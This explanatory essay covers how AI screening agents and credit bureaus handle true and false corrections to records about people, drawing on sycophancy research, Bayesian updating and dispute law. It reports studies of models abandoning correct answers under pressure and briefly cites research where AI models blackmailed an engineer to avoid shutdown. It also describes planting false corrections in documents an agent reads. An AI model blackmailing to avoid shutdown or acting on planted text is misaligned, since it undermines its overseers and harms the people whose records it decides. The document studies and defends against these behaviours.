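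To judge an agent, the landlord needs to know both the share of true corrections it accepts and the share of false ones. Without reading any evidence, an agent could get a perfect score on the first measure by accepting every correction, or on the second by refusing every correction.

Many studies of sycophancy report a single "flip rate", which is how often a model changes its answer after an objection. The last two agents in the table have the same flip rate, although one mostly changes its answer when it should and the other mostly when it shouldn't. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) criticises flip rates for this reason. A deployer needs to know how often a model accepts true corrections and how often it accepts false ones. The best balance between the two depends partly on how many of the corrections the model receives are false.

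### How far should a correction move a model?

Ideally, a model would use Bayes' rule to decide how much a correction should change its beliefs. Suppose the model is 80 percent sure that a debt on a borrower's file is correct, which is odds of 4 to 1. When it gets new evidence, it should divide those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the record were wrong than if it were right.

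The borrower first writes that the debt isn't hers but encloses no evidence. Many people who do owe the money would write the same thing, so suppose her denial is only 1.5 times as likely if the record is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the record is right fall to 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so the model should now assign it about a 73 percent chance of being right. If she had instead sent a letter from the lender confirming that she owes nothing, that letter might be 20 times as likely if the record is wrong. The odds would fall to 4/20, or 0.2 to 1, and the model should assign the record only about a 17 percent chance of being right.

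At 73 percent, the model should ask the borrower for something like the lender's letter, rather than delete the debt or dismiss her.

Repeating the denial should lower the model's confidence in the record very little, since someone who has denied a debt once will probably deny it again whether or not she owes it. A model that treated every repetition as new evidence would give the record only a 44 percent chance of being correct after four denials, so a persistent person could get it to reject a true record.

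Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to test language models. They ask a model separately how likely a claim is, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. They then calculate what the model should conclude:

P(right | letter) = P(letter | right) × P(right) / [P(letter | right) × P(right) + P(letter | wrong) × P(wrong)]

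If the model assigns such a letter a probability of 2 percent when the record is right and 40 percent when it is wrong, the result is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.08), or 17 percent again. Atwell and colleagues compare this figure with the model's actual answer. Their test doesn't require knowing the truth, so it is useful for uncertain questions, but it checks only whether the model is consistent. A model could ignore a lender's letter and still pass if it rated such letters equally likely whether the record was right or wrong.

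The Bayesian standard and the two acceptance measures can also give different results for a single case. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. By that standard, a model that accepts a perfect forgery of a lender's letter has updated properly, but it has also accepted a false correction. Over many cases, though, a model that weighs evidence well should do better on both measures.

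### Models that give way

Small open models give up correct answers easily. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three of them on questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers with another model's rebuttals, which ranged from simple disagreement to an argument with a citation. The finished models abandoned correct answers 43 to 68 percent of the time.

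Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can do harm without doing any good. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that chemistry models told their answer was wrong, whether or not it was, abandoned 22 to 32 percent of their correct answers but corrected only about 6 percent of their wrong ones. A model that changes its answers this way is treating the objection as an instruction to follow. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports the same pattern in conversational question answering, where challenges with no content led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. An affected person should therefore give the right value, as the credit bureaus ask people to do, and not just say that the record is wrong.

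A well-written argument for a false answer can mislead a model more than a bare claim. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems with three kinds of wrong suggestion. Two of them lowered performance by 7 and 11 percent on average, and the strongest lowered it by 34 percent. Some of the models that were best at solving the problems were very vulnerable to misleading justifications written by another model, and anyone disputing a record can now get a chatbot to write such a justification.

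Frontier models vary much more. Huang and Zhang tested eleven of them in about 760,000 replays of conversations in which a user objected to a model's answer and the model answered again. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, the researchers also ran each conversation without the objection and counted only the difference.

Much of this work used 240 short moral stories. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly challenged the verdict without offering another, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a difference of 13 points for stated views and 22 for mild challenges. Across ten models, how much a model yielded to stated opinions barely predicted how much it yielded to challenges. A correction such as "The debt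 is $20,000, not $80,000" resembles a stated opinion, while an objection such as "that can't be right" resembles a challenge, so a deployer should test its system on both.

Models also changed their answers far more often when they had been unsure to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5's average change was about 26 points, but it was 92 points on the ten stories where its own verdicts were most evenly split. Some of this may be reasonable, because the bare denial in the debt example should lower a model's confidence in a record from 55 percent to 45 percent, which reverses its answer, but a model that starts at 80 percent should keep its answer. A reversal is better evidence of sycophancy if the model was confident and the objection was weak.

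### Models that hold out

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite failure. They gave Claude 3.7 and several Llama models problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer, using the correct answer and often the full solution. The tested model could try again up to ten times.

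The models improved quickly over the first two to four attempts and then more slowly. On a hard mathematics competition, even the best ones finished 15 to 25 percent below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 percent. The researchers used another model to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test, it classified 63 to 100 percent of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest as the result of poor feedback.

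Some of these failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance. For example, no model scored above 20 percent on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication. But on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option they had already learned was wrong, when they could have reached the right one by elimination. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the length of the problem explained this.

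Specific feedback helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73 percent on the mathematics competition when given detailed explanations, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Newer models may use feedback better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. Correcting the amount of a debt is also easier than correcting a proof, because the borrower can state the right figure.

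### Why reducing one failure can increase the other

Shapira and colleagues looked for both failures in newer models. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions, along with a claim that a particular answer was right. The claim came from the user or from a source that seemed reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a search tool. In one comparison, half of the claims were true and corrected a mistake the model had made, and the other half were false.

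| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted the reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better if one considers only the user's claims. But it accepted 27 percent of the reliable source's corrections, and since half of those were true, it accepted at most 54 percent of the true ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98 percent, so it must have accepted at least 96 percent of the false ones. These averages don't reveal the exact shares, which is another reason to report true and false corrections separately.

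Simple remedies made models less willing to accept claims from both users and reliable sources. Telling models not to defer to the user had this effect, even though the instruction didn't mention reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models.

The researchers then took two small open models and, in each, set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers instead searched for the weights behind acceptance of reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 they found were the same. The two behaviors therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, at least in these models. Training a model only to stick to its answers will probably make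 it resist some good evidence as well.

Shapira and colleagues found little sign that sycophancy on factual questions comes from a wish to please the user, though people often explain it that way. Models followed a user's false claim about as often when they believed only a private grader would see their answer.

Models still followed an unsupported claim more often if it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and Atwell and colleagues also found that the user's opinion had extra influence. This could put affected people like Ana at a disadvantage, because the landlord is the screening agent's user. If the landlord says "I'm sure she was evicted" and Ana says she wasn't, with no evidence on either side, the agent may give the landlord's claim more weight.

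### Mixing true and false corrections

To avoid teaching a model always to agree or always to refuse, developers can train it on both kinds of correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, did this with trivia questions:

1. Two small models answer a question separately, so that they sometimes disagree.
2. They argue for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, some trying to persuade and others inclined to accept or resist. The result is a tree of possible conversations.
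3. Software gives each reply a point if it contains the right answer, plus a point for every right answer later in the same branch.
4. The software compares alternative replies to the same message and marks the one with more points as better.
5. The researchers discard some examples of resisting, which are more common, until the two kinds are balanced. They then train a model to prefer the better replies.

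They also trained versions of the model on only one kind of example. The table shows how a 70-billion-weight Llama model did on new conversations. In half of them, the other speaker tried to talk the model out of a right answer, and in the other half, the speaker tried to correct a wrong one.

| Training | Ended with the right answer after a false correction | Ended with the right answer after a true correction |
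|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 80% | 69% |

Training the model only to resist false corrections left it almost unable to accept true ones. It also didn't help the model handle false corrections, partly because the model sometimes refused to answer. Training on a balance of true and false corrections improved both results, though the model still failed to use almost a third of the true ones.

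The models in this experiment are old, but applying it to disputes about people raises a more basic difficulty. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed a smaller model with the same training and found that it decided mainly by comparing the plausibility it assigned to the two answers. That works for trivia, because the right answer is often in a model's training data even if the model didn't give it at first. But the training data doesn't include where Ana Ruiz lived in 2023. A model that relies on plausibility may accept claims from people in common circumstances and reject claims from people in unusual ones.

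Training data for disputes should therefore vary the evidence while keeping the borrower's story the same. In one example, she encloses a lender's letter about the disputed account, and the model should accept her correction. In another, the letter is about a different account, and the model should point this out. In a third, she encloses nothing, and the model should ask for proof. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) uses a similar method to train simulated students. They learn to give up a misconception when a teacher's feedback addresses it, and otherwise to keep it or question the feedback.

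### Rewarding the right answer

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and gets a reward for good ones. If people rate the responses, they may favor those that agree with them. To train a model to handle disputes, developers can instead use cases with known answers and reward the model only if its final answer is right, whether or not it agreed with the person.

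The share of true corrections in the training data also affects what a model learns. If half of the corrections are true, a model that always agrees or always refuses is right half the time, and a model can do better only by telling true corrections from false ones. But if 90 percent are false, a model can earn 90 percent of the reward by rejecting every correction.

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic before training on people's preferences as they were when finished. Researchers have usually blamed that stage for sycophancy, but it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. A developer who changes only how people rate responses may therefore miss most of the problem, which seems to come from the text and example conversations used earlier in training.

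Rewarding correct answers in general doesn't solve the problem either. The last stage of training for one of these models, OLMo 3, rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. Afterwards, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 68 percent of the time, up from 64, and agreed with users' opinions 94 percent of the time, up from 82. Another model, Tülu 3, changed little at that stage. Training probably has to reward correct answers in conversations where someone disputes the answer, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly.

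### Training on Bayesian reasoning

Without specific training, language models don't follow Bayes' rule very well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that they generally violate it when they get new information in a conversation. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models and found that larger ones accumulated evidence better but didn't reliably use what they had inferred to make better predictions.

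Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the skill directly in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller preferred. Over five rounds, the model should work out how much the traveller cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers wrote a program that does this perfectly by Bayes' rule, keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences and updating them all after each choice.

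They then trained copies of the same model in two ways. One copy learned to imitate an assistant that always chose the right flight. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including the mistakes it made in early rounds, when it had little information.

| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% | 37% |
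| Trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian program itself | 58% | 81% |

The Bayesian program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that always answers correctly, because its guesses depend only on what it has seen so far. A teacher that already knows the answer in the first round can't show a model how to learn from evidence.

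Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared these models further in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained to imitate the Bayesian program made the same recommendation as the program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on right answers. It also tended to make more sensible mistakes, favoring the program's second choice over its third. When the researchers made three of a traveller's choices random, both models agreed with the program less often. Disputes involve worse problems than random choices because some people, unlike the simulated travellers, have a reason to mislead the model.

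Atwell and colleagues trained a very small Llama model to be more consistent with its own estimates. In one version, they collected the 600 answers that came closest to Bayes' rule and trained the model to give those answers whether or not anyone had stated an opinion. The extra influence of the user's opinion fell by about 90 percent. But the influence of a third party's opinion, which had been close to zero, rose sharply, so the model's total shift towards other people's opinions fell by only about a third. A test of deference to users alone would have missed the rise in third-party influence.

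Another option is to have ordinary software calculate how much new evidence should change a model's belief. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that started with a strong belief and then read 25 facts for it and 25 against it. The model's own estimate fell to 0.51, as if its earlier belief no longer counted. When software combined the earlier belief with the model's reading of the evidence, the estimate was 0.74.

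A deployer could do the same with disputes. The model would classify the lender's letter by type of evidence, and software would apply a likelihood ratio taken from past cases. If 20 percent of people with incorrect records had sent such a letter, compared with 1 percent of people with correct records, the ratio would be 20. An auditor could also check the ratio. This method is less useful for unusual evidence, since there may be no similar past cases.

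### Learning to weigh sources

The source of a claim already has some influence on whether models accept it. When Shapira and colleagues told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, the models followed sources with higher percentages more often. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

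Developers could train models on the same kind of statement. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of a yes-or-no fact, and a source contradicts it. If the source is right half the time, the model should stay at 80 percent. If the source is right 90 percent of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 31 percent, and if 99 percent, to 4 percent. A developer could generate thousands of such cases and penalise the model more the further its answer is from the correct probability. Shapira and colleagues used these statements only for testing, so they did not measure how well such training would work.

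A model would also have to learn to distinguish a source from a user's report of what it says. In the same study, a user's claim that a search tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. If Ana writes that the Tucson court lists a different date of birth, the agent has only her word for it. It should look up the court record and give her claim much more weight if the record matches.

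### Designs that make a correction take effect

Even if a model accepts a correction, it may go on using the old information. Some designs prevent this by construction.

A **concept bottleneck model** makes its decision in two stages. The first stage turns the documents into a short list of facts that a person can read, and the second decides from that list alone. For Ana, suppose the list and the points for each entry are as follows:

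| Fact | Recorded | Points | Corrected | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays rent on time | Yes | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Earns at least three times the rent | Yes | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| Has a prior eviction | Yes | −4 | No | 0 |
| Total | | −1 | | +3 |

The landlord accepts anyone with a total above zero. Once someone changes the eviction entry to "no", the decision has to change, because the second stage doesn't receive the judgment or the agent's note about it. The list also shows Ana what to dispute. But the designers have to choose the facts in advance, and may leave out one that matters. If the first stage passes on a finely graded score instead of a yes or no, that score can also carry information about other things, and correcting it may have unexpected effects.

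An **argumentation-based system** represents a case as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. It accepts an argument only if it rejects every argument against it. It accepts "Refuse Ana, because she was evicted" until she argues that the eviction judgment belongs to someone else. If the landlord objects that she has given no proof, the system accepts the argument for refusal again. If she then sends her Denver lease, the system rejects the landlord's objection, accepts her argument, and rejects the argument for refusal unless someone makes a new argument. A reviewer can read the reason for each step.

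*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* applies this approach mainly to disputes about rules. Its example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could challenge the refusal, the reasoning from her leave to the refusal, or the rule for everyone. If she succeeds, the bank might add an exception for parental leave. The paper sets aside disputes about a specific input as "trivial", because the bank could fix the input without changing its model. But Rebecca Sheppard's four attempts to remove her ex-husband's loan show how hard it can be to get a company to accept that an input is wrong. An argumentation system would still need a person or a model to judge whether a lease is genuine and what it proves.

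**Editable memory** keeps facts in separate entries outside the model's weights, where they are much easier to correct. Each entry should record where the fact came from and which other entries depend on it. If the agent's note about Ana's eviction had pointed to the Tucson judgment, software could have found and removed the note, along with anything the agent had concluded from it, once the match with that judgment was rejected. The agent could then have decided again from the remaining information.

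Someone still has to decide what a message should change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a method that splits a user's feedback into parts and sorts them before a model learns from them. Some parts call for a lasting fix, some apply only under certain conditions, and some shouldn't change anything. If Ana writes that the eviction isn't hers and that she prefers to hear from the landlord by phone, the first should correct her file and the second should affect only how the landlord contacts her. Neither should teach the agent to doubt every eviction record.

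These designs guarantee that an accepted correction affects the decision, whether the correction is true or false. They don't make the system better at choosing which corrections to accept.

### Does the training carry over?

A developer can't train a model on every kind of dispute, so the training has to work for cases the model hasn't seen. Some evidence suggests that it can. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained on flights also got better at recommending hotels and at shopping on the web. After Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained their Llama model on trivia debates, the rate at which it adopted misinformation on other sets of questions fell from 61 to 23 percent.

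However, training on one wording may not protect a model against another, since models that resist stated opinions may still yield to challenges. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that deferring to users on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising their work or endorsing their moral views, so a model could stop doing one and continue doing the others.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests what kind of training carries over best, though it addresses a different problem. AI models placed in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like the test improved a model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different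 from facing the dilemma.

Including reasons in the training data seems to have made the training more effective. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, training on responses that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 3 percent, while training on the same responses without the reasoning cut it only to 15 percent.

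By analogy, training examples for disputes should explain why a lender's letter is stronger evidence than a bare denial, and why a letter about another account is irrelevant. A model that had learned those reasons might handle a court order or a doctor's certificate sensibly without having seen one in training. This is only a guess, because behaving well in a dilemma and weighing evidence are different skills, and a model trained to treat Ana fairly could still misjudge her lease.

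None of these experiments used real disputes by people affected by a decision. The researchers used exam questions, trivia, moral stories and imaginary flights, and usually wrote the objections themselves or had a model write them. The closest is *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which includes 1,000 examples of more natural feedback on chatbot responses. The feedback raised the share of cases in which a large model fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent, and a small model's share from 26 to 53 percent, so it contains information that models can use. But a user who complains about a bad answer usually just wants a better one, and has much less reason to lie than someone about to lose an apartment.

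A better test would start with closed disputes, such as credit-report cases in which the original loan documents show who was right. Researchers would remove the names, give a model what each person sent, including blurred photographs and angry letters, and count the true and false corrections it accepted. They should also test the model on kinds of dispute left out of its training data. For example, a model trained on cases where people were listed as owing a stranger's debt could be tested on settled card balances or mistaken evictions. They should also compare results for people who write well and people who don't, because the model may have learned to recognise good writing rather than true corrections.

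## What happens when corrections are false or malicious?

A man who owes $3,000 on a credit card can dispute the debt on the same form, and in the same words, as a man who has paid it off. If he knows the debt is his, or doesn't care whether it is, his dispute is an adversarial correction. Companies often cite such disputes as a reason to restrict or ignore corrections in general, so honest people are also affected by how common they are and what it takes to stop them.

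### Who files them and what they gain

Credit-repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports. This can be honest work, since some entries are wrong. But customers can also benefit from challenging accurate entries, because a US credit bureau must delete an entry that it can't verify in time. If the lender never replies, a real debt disappears from the report, and the next lender takes a risk it can't see. Experian told ProPublica that some firms "mislead consumers into believing they can remove accurate information."

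A false claim of identity theft can work faster than an ordinary dispute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to block a debt from a person's report within four business days if the person proves their identity and sends an official identity-theft report and a statement that the debt isn't theirs. Real victims need this rule because the lender's records show the debt in their name, so an ordinary dispute would probably fail. For the same reason, the rule is useful to someone who spent the money and wants to deny the debt.

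Credit bureaus find identity theft claims hard to judge. A January 2023 CFPB report describes a person who told all three bureaus that a relative had opened seven accounts in their name. TransUnion verified one account, updated two and deleted the others. Experian deleted one at most and confirmed the rest. Either Experian left a thief's debts on a victim's file, or TransUnion deleted debts the person really owed.

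Some people file corrections about someone else. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects cases in which AI may be increasing the number of requests that governments receive. One case involves challenges to US voter registrations, in which one person can ask officials to remove another from the electoral roll. Someone who files a false challenge may lose nothing, while the voter has to defend her registration. A rival for Ana Ruiz's apartment could similarly send the landlord's screening agent a false correction about her.

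Many unfounded corrections are sincere, though. Ireland's Data Protection Commission often hears from patients who want an old diagnosis removed because a later doctor changed it, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The regulator considers the file accurate because it records what the first doctor concluded at the time. These patients are mistaken about the law, and nobody should treat them as liars.

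### More corrections, or more false ones?

In December 2025 the CFPB blamed the surge in complaints about US credit bureaus partly on credit-repair firms, social-media advice and AI agents. It also listed more innocent causes, such as more people using the complaint system and more of them returning to it. Experian had argued in a July 2025 letter to the agency that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate.

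The industry's main evidence has been a 2021 study, commissioned by the bureaus, in which about 45 percent of complaints seemed to use a template. But a template doesn't show whether the debt belongs to the person complaining. The bureaus' filters even caught people who had copied the sample letters the government publishes for this purpose. Letters written with ChatGPT also tend to share phrases, as the CFPB pointed out, so similar wording will become an even less reliable sign that a credit-repair firm is involved.

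On the other side, the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, cites a CFPB finding that only about 3 percent of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 were flagged as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. This figure doesn't measure how many complaints were false either, since a third party can file a true complaint and a person can lie on their own behalf. It also leaves out complaints from firms that hide their involvement well.

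The group's better argument is that there are more than enough real errors to account for all the complaints. The FTC's 2012 study suggested that about one adult in five has an error on a credit report, which would mean more than 40 million people have something to correct. Americans filed nearly 5 million credit-reporting complaints in 2025. These figures don't prove, however, that the people who complained were the ones with errors.

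Ireland's experience makes it easier to separate the volume of complaints from their falsity. Contacts with its data protection regulator rose 45 percent in 2025, and in the first months of 2026 they were 60 percent above 2024 levels. An official attributed the rise largely to people drafting complaints with language models and said other European regulators were seeing the same thing, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that some people include the chatbot's follow-up replies or their own prompt when they paste in the complaint.

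The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, including requests for advice, up from 11,091 the year before. Of these, 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process, 27 percent more than in 2024. That implies about 2,670 in 2024, so the share going forward fell from roughly 24 to 21 percent, and only about one in seven of the additional cases went forward. This fits the commission's warning that AI-drafted complaints are often inaccurate or invalid, but the rise in cases going forward suggests that not all of the increase was junk. The figures can't show how many people were lying, because a case can also drop out when the regulator answers a question or the company fixes the problem.

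The wider evidence is suggestive at best. Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges in submissions across 11 countries that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI, including a 55 percent rise in cases at some German social courts in 2025. The researchers say their method can't establish cause, and only some of the surges they charted began around the release of ChatGPT. In nearly every surge, people seemed to be submitting AI-written text by hand, and the researchers saw no sign yet of AI agents filing on their own.

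Making filing easier will bring in honest people who used to give up. In the FTC's follow-up survey, half of those who still believed their credit reports were wrong planned to stop disputing them. If a chatbot persuades them to write one more letter, the number of true complaints will rise along with the total. In *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests*, the lawyers Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026) advise companies that a person's request for their data isn't invalid, unfounded or excessive just because they used AI to draft it.

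### A filter that caught the wrong people

In 2020 and 2021, the credit bureaus screened out complaints on a large scale when they suspected that third parties had sent them, usually without asking the consumer. For mailed disputes, they looked at signs such as ink color, font and envelope size. The share of CFPB complaints that ended in relief fell from nearly 25 percent in 2019 to less than 2 percent in 2021.

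The bureaus relaxed the screens in 2022, which let the CFPB test them. If the screens had mostly removed baseless complaints, those that got through should have been unusually strong. The agency compared complaints that had passed the strict screens with later ones, counting only replies from staff who had worked in both periods. The share of complaints that won relief rose from 14 percent under the strict screens to more than 56 percent afterwards. Nearly 24,000 people whom the bureaus had previously screened out got relief after the change.

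This doesn't mean that 56 percent of the complaints were true. The bureaus were under pressure from the agency in 2022 and may have become more generous with everyone, and some of the 24,000 may have come back about a different error. Still, the screens probably weren't good at picking out false complaints.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 percent of true corrections and 20 percent of false ones. The reliability of the accepted changes then depends on the base rate, which is the share of incoming corrections that are true.

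| Incoming corrections | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Accepted corrections that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 true, 300 false | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| 100 true, 900 false | 90 | 180 | 33% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but in the second, two out of three accepted corrections put something false in a file. To bring the share of accepted corrections that are true back to 91 percent while still accepting 90 true ones, the reviewer could accept only eight or nine of the 900 false ones, or about 1 percent instead of 20 percent.

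A reviewer is unlikely to improve that much just by reading more carefully, so a company will probably demand documents. Say that 60 percent of honest people can produce the right document, 5 percent of dishonest people can forge it, and the reviewer judges requests that include one as accurately as before. The company now accepts 54 true corrections and 9 false ones, so 86 percent of its changes are right. But it turns away 46 of the 100 honest people, up from 10.

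An overall accuracy score would hide this, and it can reward a model in training for rejecting everything. If 900 of 1,000 corrections are false, the original reviewer decides 81 percent of cases correctly, while one who refuses everyone gets 90 percent right. A company that judges its staff by such a score can likewise reward them for refusing every correction.

A flood of false filings doesn't reduce the number of real errors. If 700 people file true corrections and 6,300 false ones also arrive, a reviewer who accepts 90% of true corrections still accepts 630 of the 700. Honest people suffer because the queue is ten times as long and because of whatever the company does to shorten it.

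Nobody knows which row describes American credit disputes, because nobody has checked a random sample of them against the original loan documents. The choice of defences depends most on what share of complaints are illegitimate, but until somebody does this check, any claim that most of them are is a guess.

### What disclosure gives away

Telling people which inputs decided their case helps them find errors, but it also shows dishonest people what to lie about. Researchers call the general problem strategic classification. Once people know a rule, they change what it measures, and the rule works less well.

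The lender described earlier estimates repayment from income and debt and approves anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. Among applicants who earn $50,000, those who owe $60,000 have a 55 percent chance, and those who owe $80,000 have a 40 percent chance. After the lender publishes its formula, some people who owe $80,000 pay off part of their debt, which is good for everyone. But if 60 others who owe $80,000 falsely "correct" their debt to $60,000, and the lender can't tell them from 100 people who really owe that much, the average chance of repayment among the 160 is about 49 percent. The lender then has reason to refuse them all. The 100 honest applicants lose loans they would have got if the formula had stayed secret or the lender had been able to check the corrections.

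Being able to check a correction matters more here than keeping the reasons for a decision secret. Telling Ana Ruiz that an eviction judgment decided her case would do little to help a liar in her position, because the landlord can look up whose judgment it is in the court's files. Disclosure is riskier when the fact comes only from the applicant, such as years of informal work experience. It is riskier still when the company reveals the exact threshold, because a liar then knows the smallest lie that would work.

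A single applicant also learns much less than a credit-repair firm that sees thousands of notices. Even if each notice reveals little, the firm can work out which codes, documents and phrases succeed, so hiding the decisive input from Ana would do little to stop it.

### Corrections planted where an agent will read them

An AI agent can encounter a false correction even if nobody has filed one. Someone can put text that looks like an official update to their own record, or another person's, on a web page or in a document that the agent will open. If the agent saves the claim in its memory, the claim may influence later cases after the record of its source is lost.

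Experiments described earlier give some idea of the risk. A small model often answered wrongly when its search results conflicted, and most models in another study gave a user's report of a search result nearly as much weight as the result itself. Neither experiment measured attacks on a working agent that makes decisions about people, and stronger models may handle conflicting documents better.

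Much of the protection has to come from the system around the model. The agent can treat a correction it finds as a lead, and change a record only after checking with the court, employer or lender concerned through a channel that whoever wrote the correction doesn't control. If the agent's saved notes also name their sources, as suggested earlier, the company can trace every decision that relied on a planted source. These measures put almost no burden on honest people, who don't have to do anything extra.

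### When the law lets a company refuse

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau may stop investigating a dispute that it reasonably finds "frivolous or irrelevant", for instance because the person hasn't supplied enough information. It must then tell the person why, and what information is missing, within five business days. The test applies to the dispute itself, so suspecting that a credit-repair firm wrote the letter isn't enough to stop investigating. The CFPB has found bureaus and lenders applying this exception too broadly by demanding particular documents from people who had already sent enough information.

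The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request for access or rectification, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In March 2026 the EU's highest court ruled for the first time on whether someone's first request to an organisation could be excessive. A man in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. Thirteen days later he asked what data it held about him. The optician refused, citing articles and blog posts that said he did this to many companies and then claimed compensation. He denied any abuse and demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

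The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) says that even a person's first request for information about their data can be abusive, if the company shows that the person made it to create grounds for compensation rather than to learn how the company used their data. A court should consider whether the person had to hand over the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. A person wrongly refused can claim compensation only if they suffered real damage and their own conduct was not its main cause. The judges left the German court to decide whether the request in this case was abusive.

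This exception is narrow. *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026) stresses that the company has the burden of proof and that a public record of similar claims isn't enough on its own. Jarbekk and Axelsson (2026), in *Privacy Corner*, doubt that most companies could find even such a record, since few people leave one. They also describe an Austrian case in which a gaming platform gave a customer only partial information because it thought he was gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The regulator ordered a full answer, because people don't have to justify a request and may use the information in court.

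The right to rectification covers only inaccurate data, so a bank that receives a false correction can check the evidence and refuse if the existing entry is right. It will rarely need the exception for abusive requests, since it has to prove abuse only if it wants to refuse without checking. Requiring proof in that case seems right, because someone who makes repeated claims may still have a stranger's debt on his file.

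A European Commission proposal from November 2025 might broaden what counts as abuse of the right of access. It describes people's use of the right for purposes "other than the protection of their data" as abuse, though its example is the Brillen Rottler tactic and the burden of proof would stay with the company. If courts apply the wording beyond that example, a request made mainly to fight a refused loan could count as abuse.

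### What each defence costs honest people

Proof of identity stops rivals and firms acting without permission, but it doesn't stop people from lying about their own debts. In January 2026 the credit bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to require more identification, confirm users by phone, and limit the number of complaints from one phone number or internet address. An address limit could shut out people who share a connection in a library or a homeless shelter. The National Consumer Law Center opposes all of these measures. Schmitz and colleagues are more supportive of identity checks and recommend building digital identity into the most exposed government services. An honest person who fails a check loses a few days if the company asks a second question, but may lose a home if it sends a postcard saying it doesn't believe the dispute is hers, as TransUnion did to Rebecca Sheppard.

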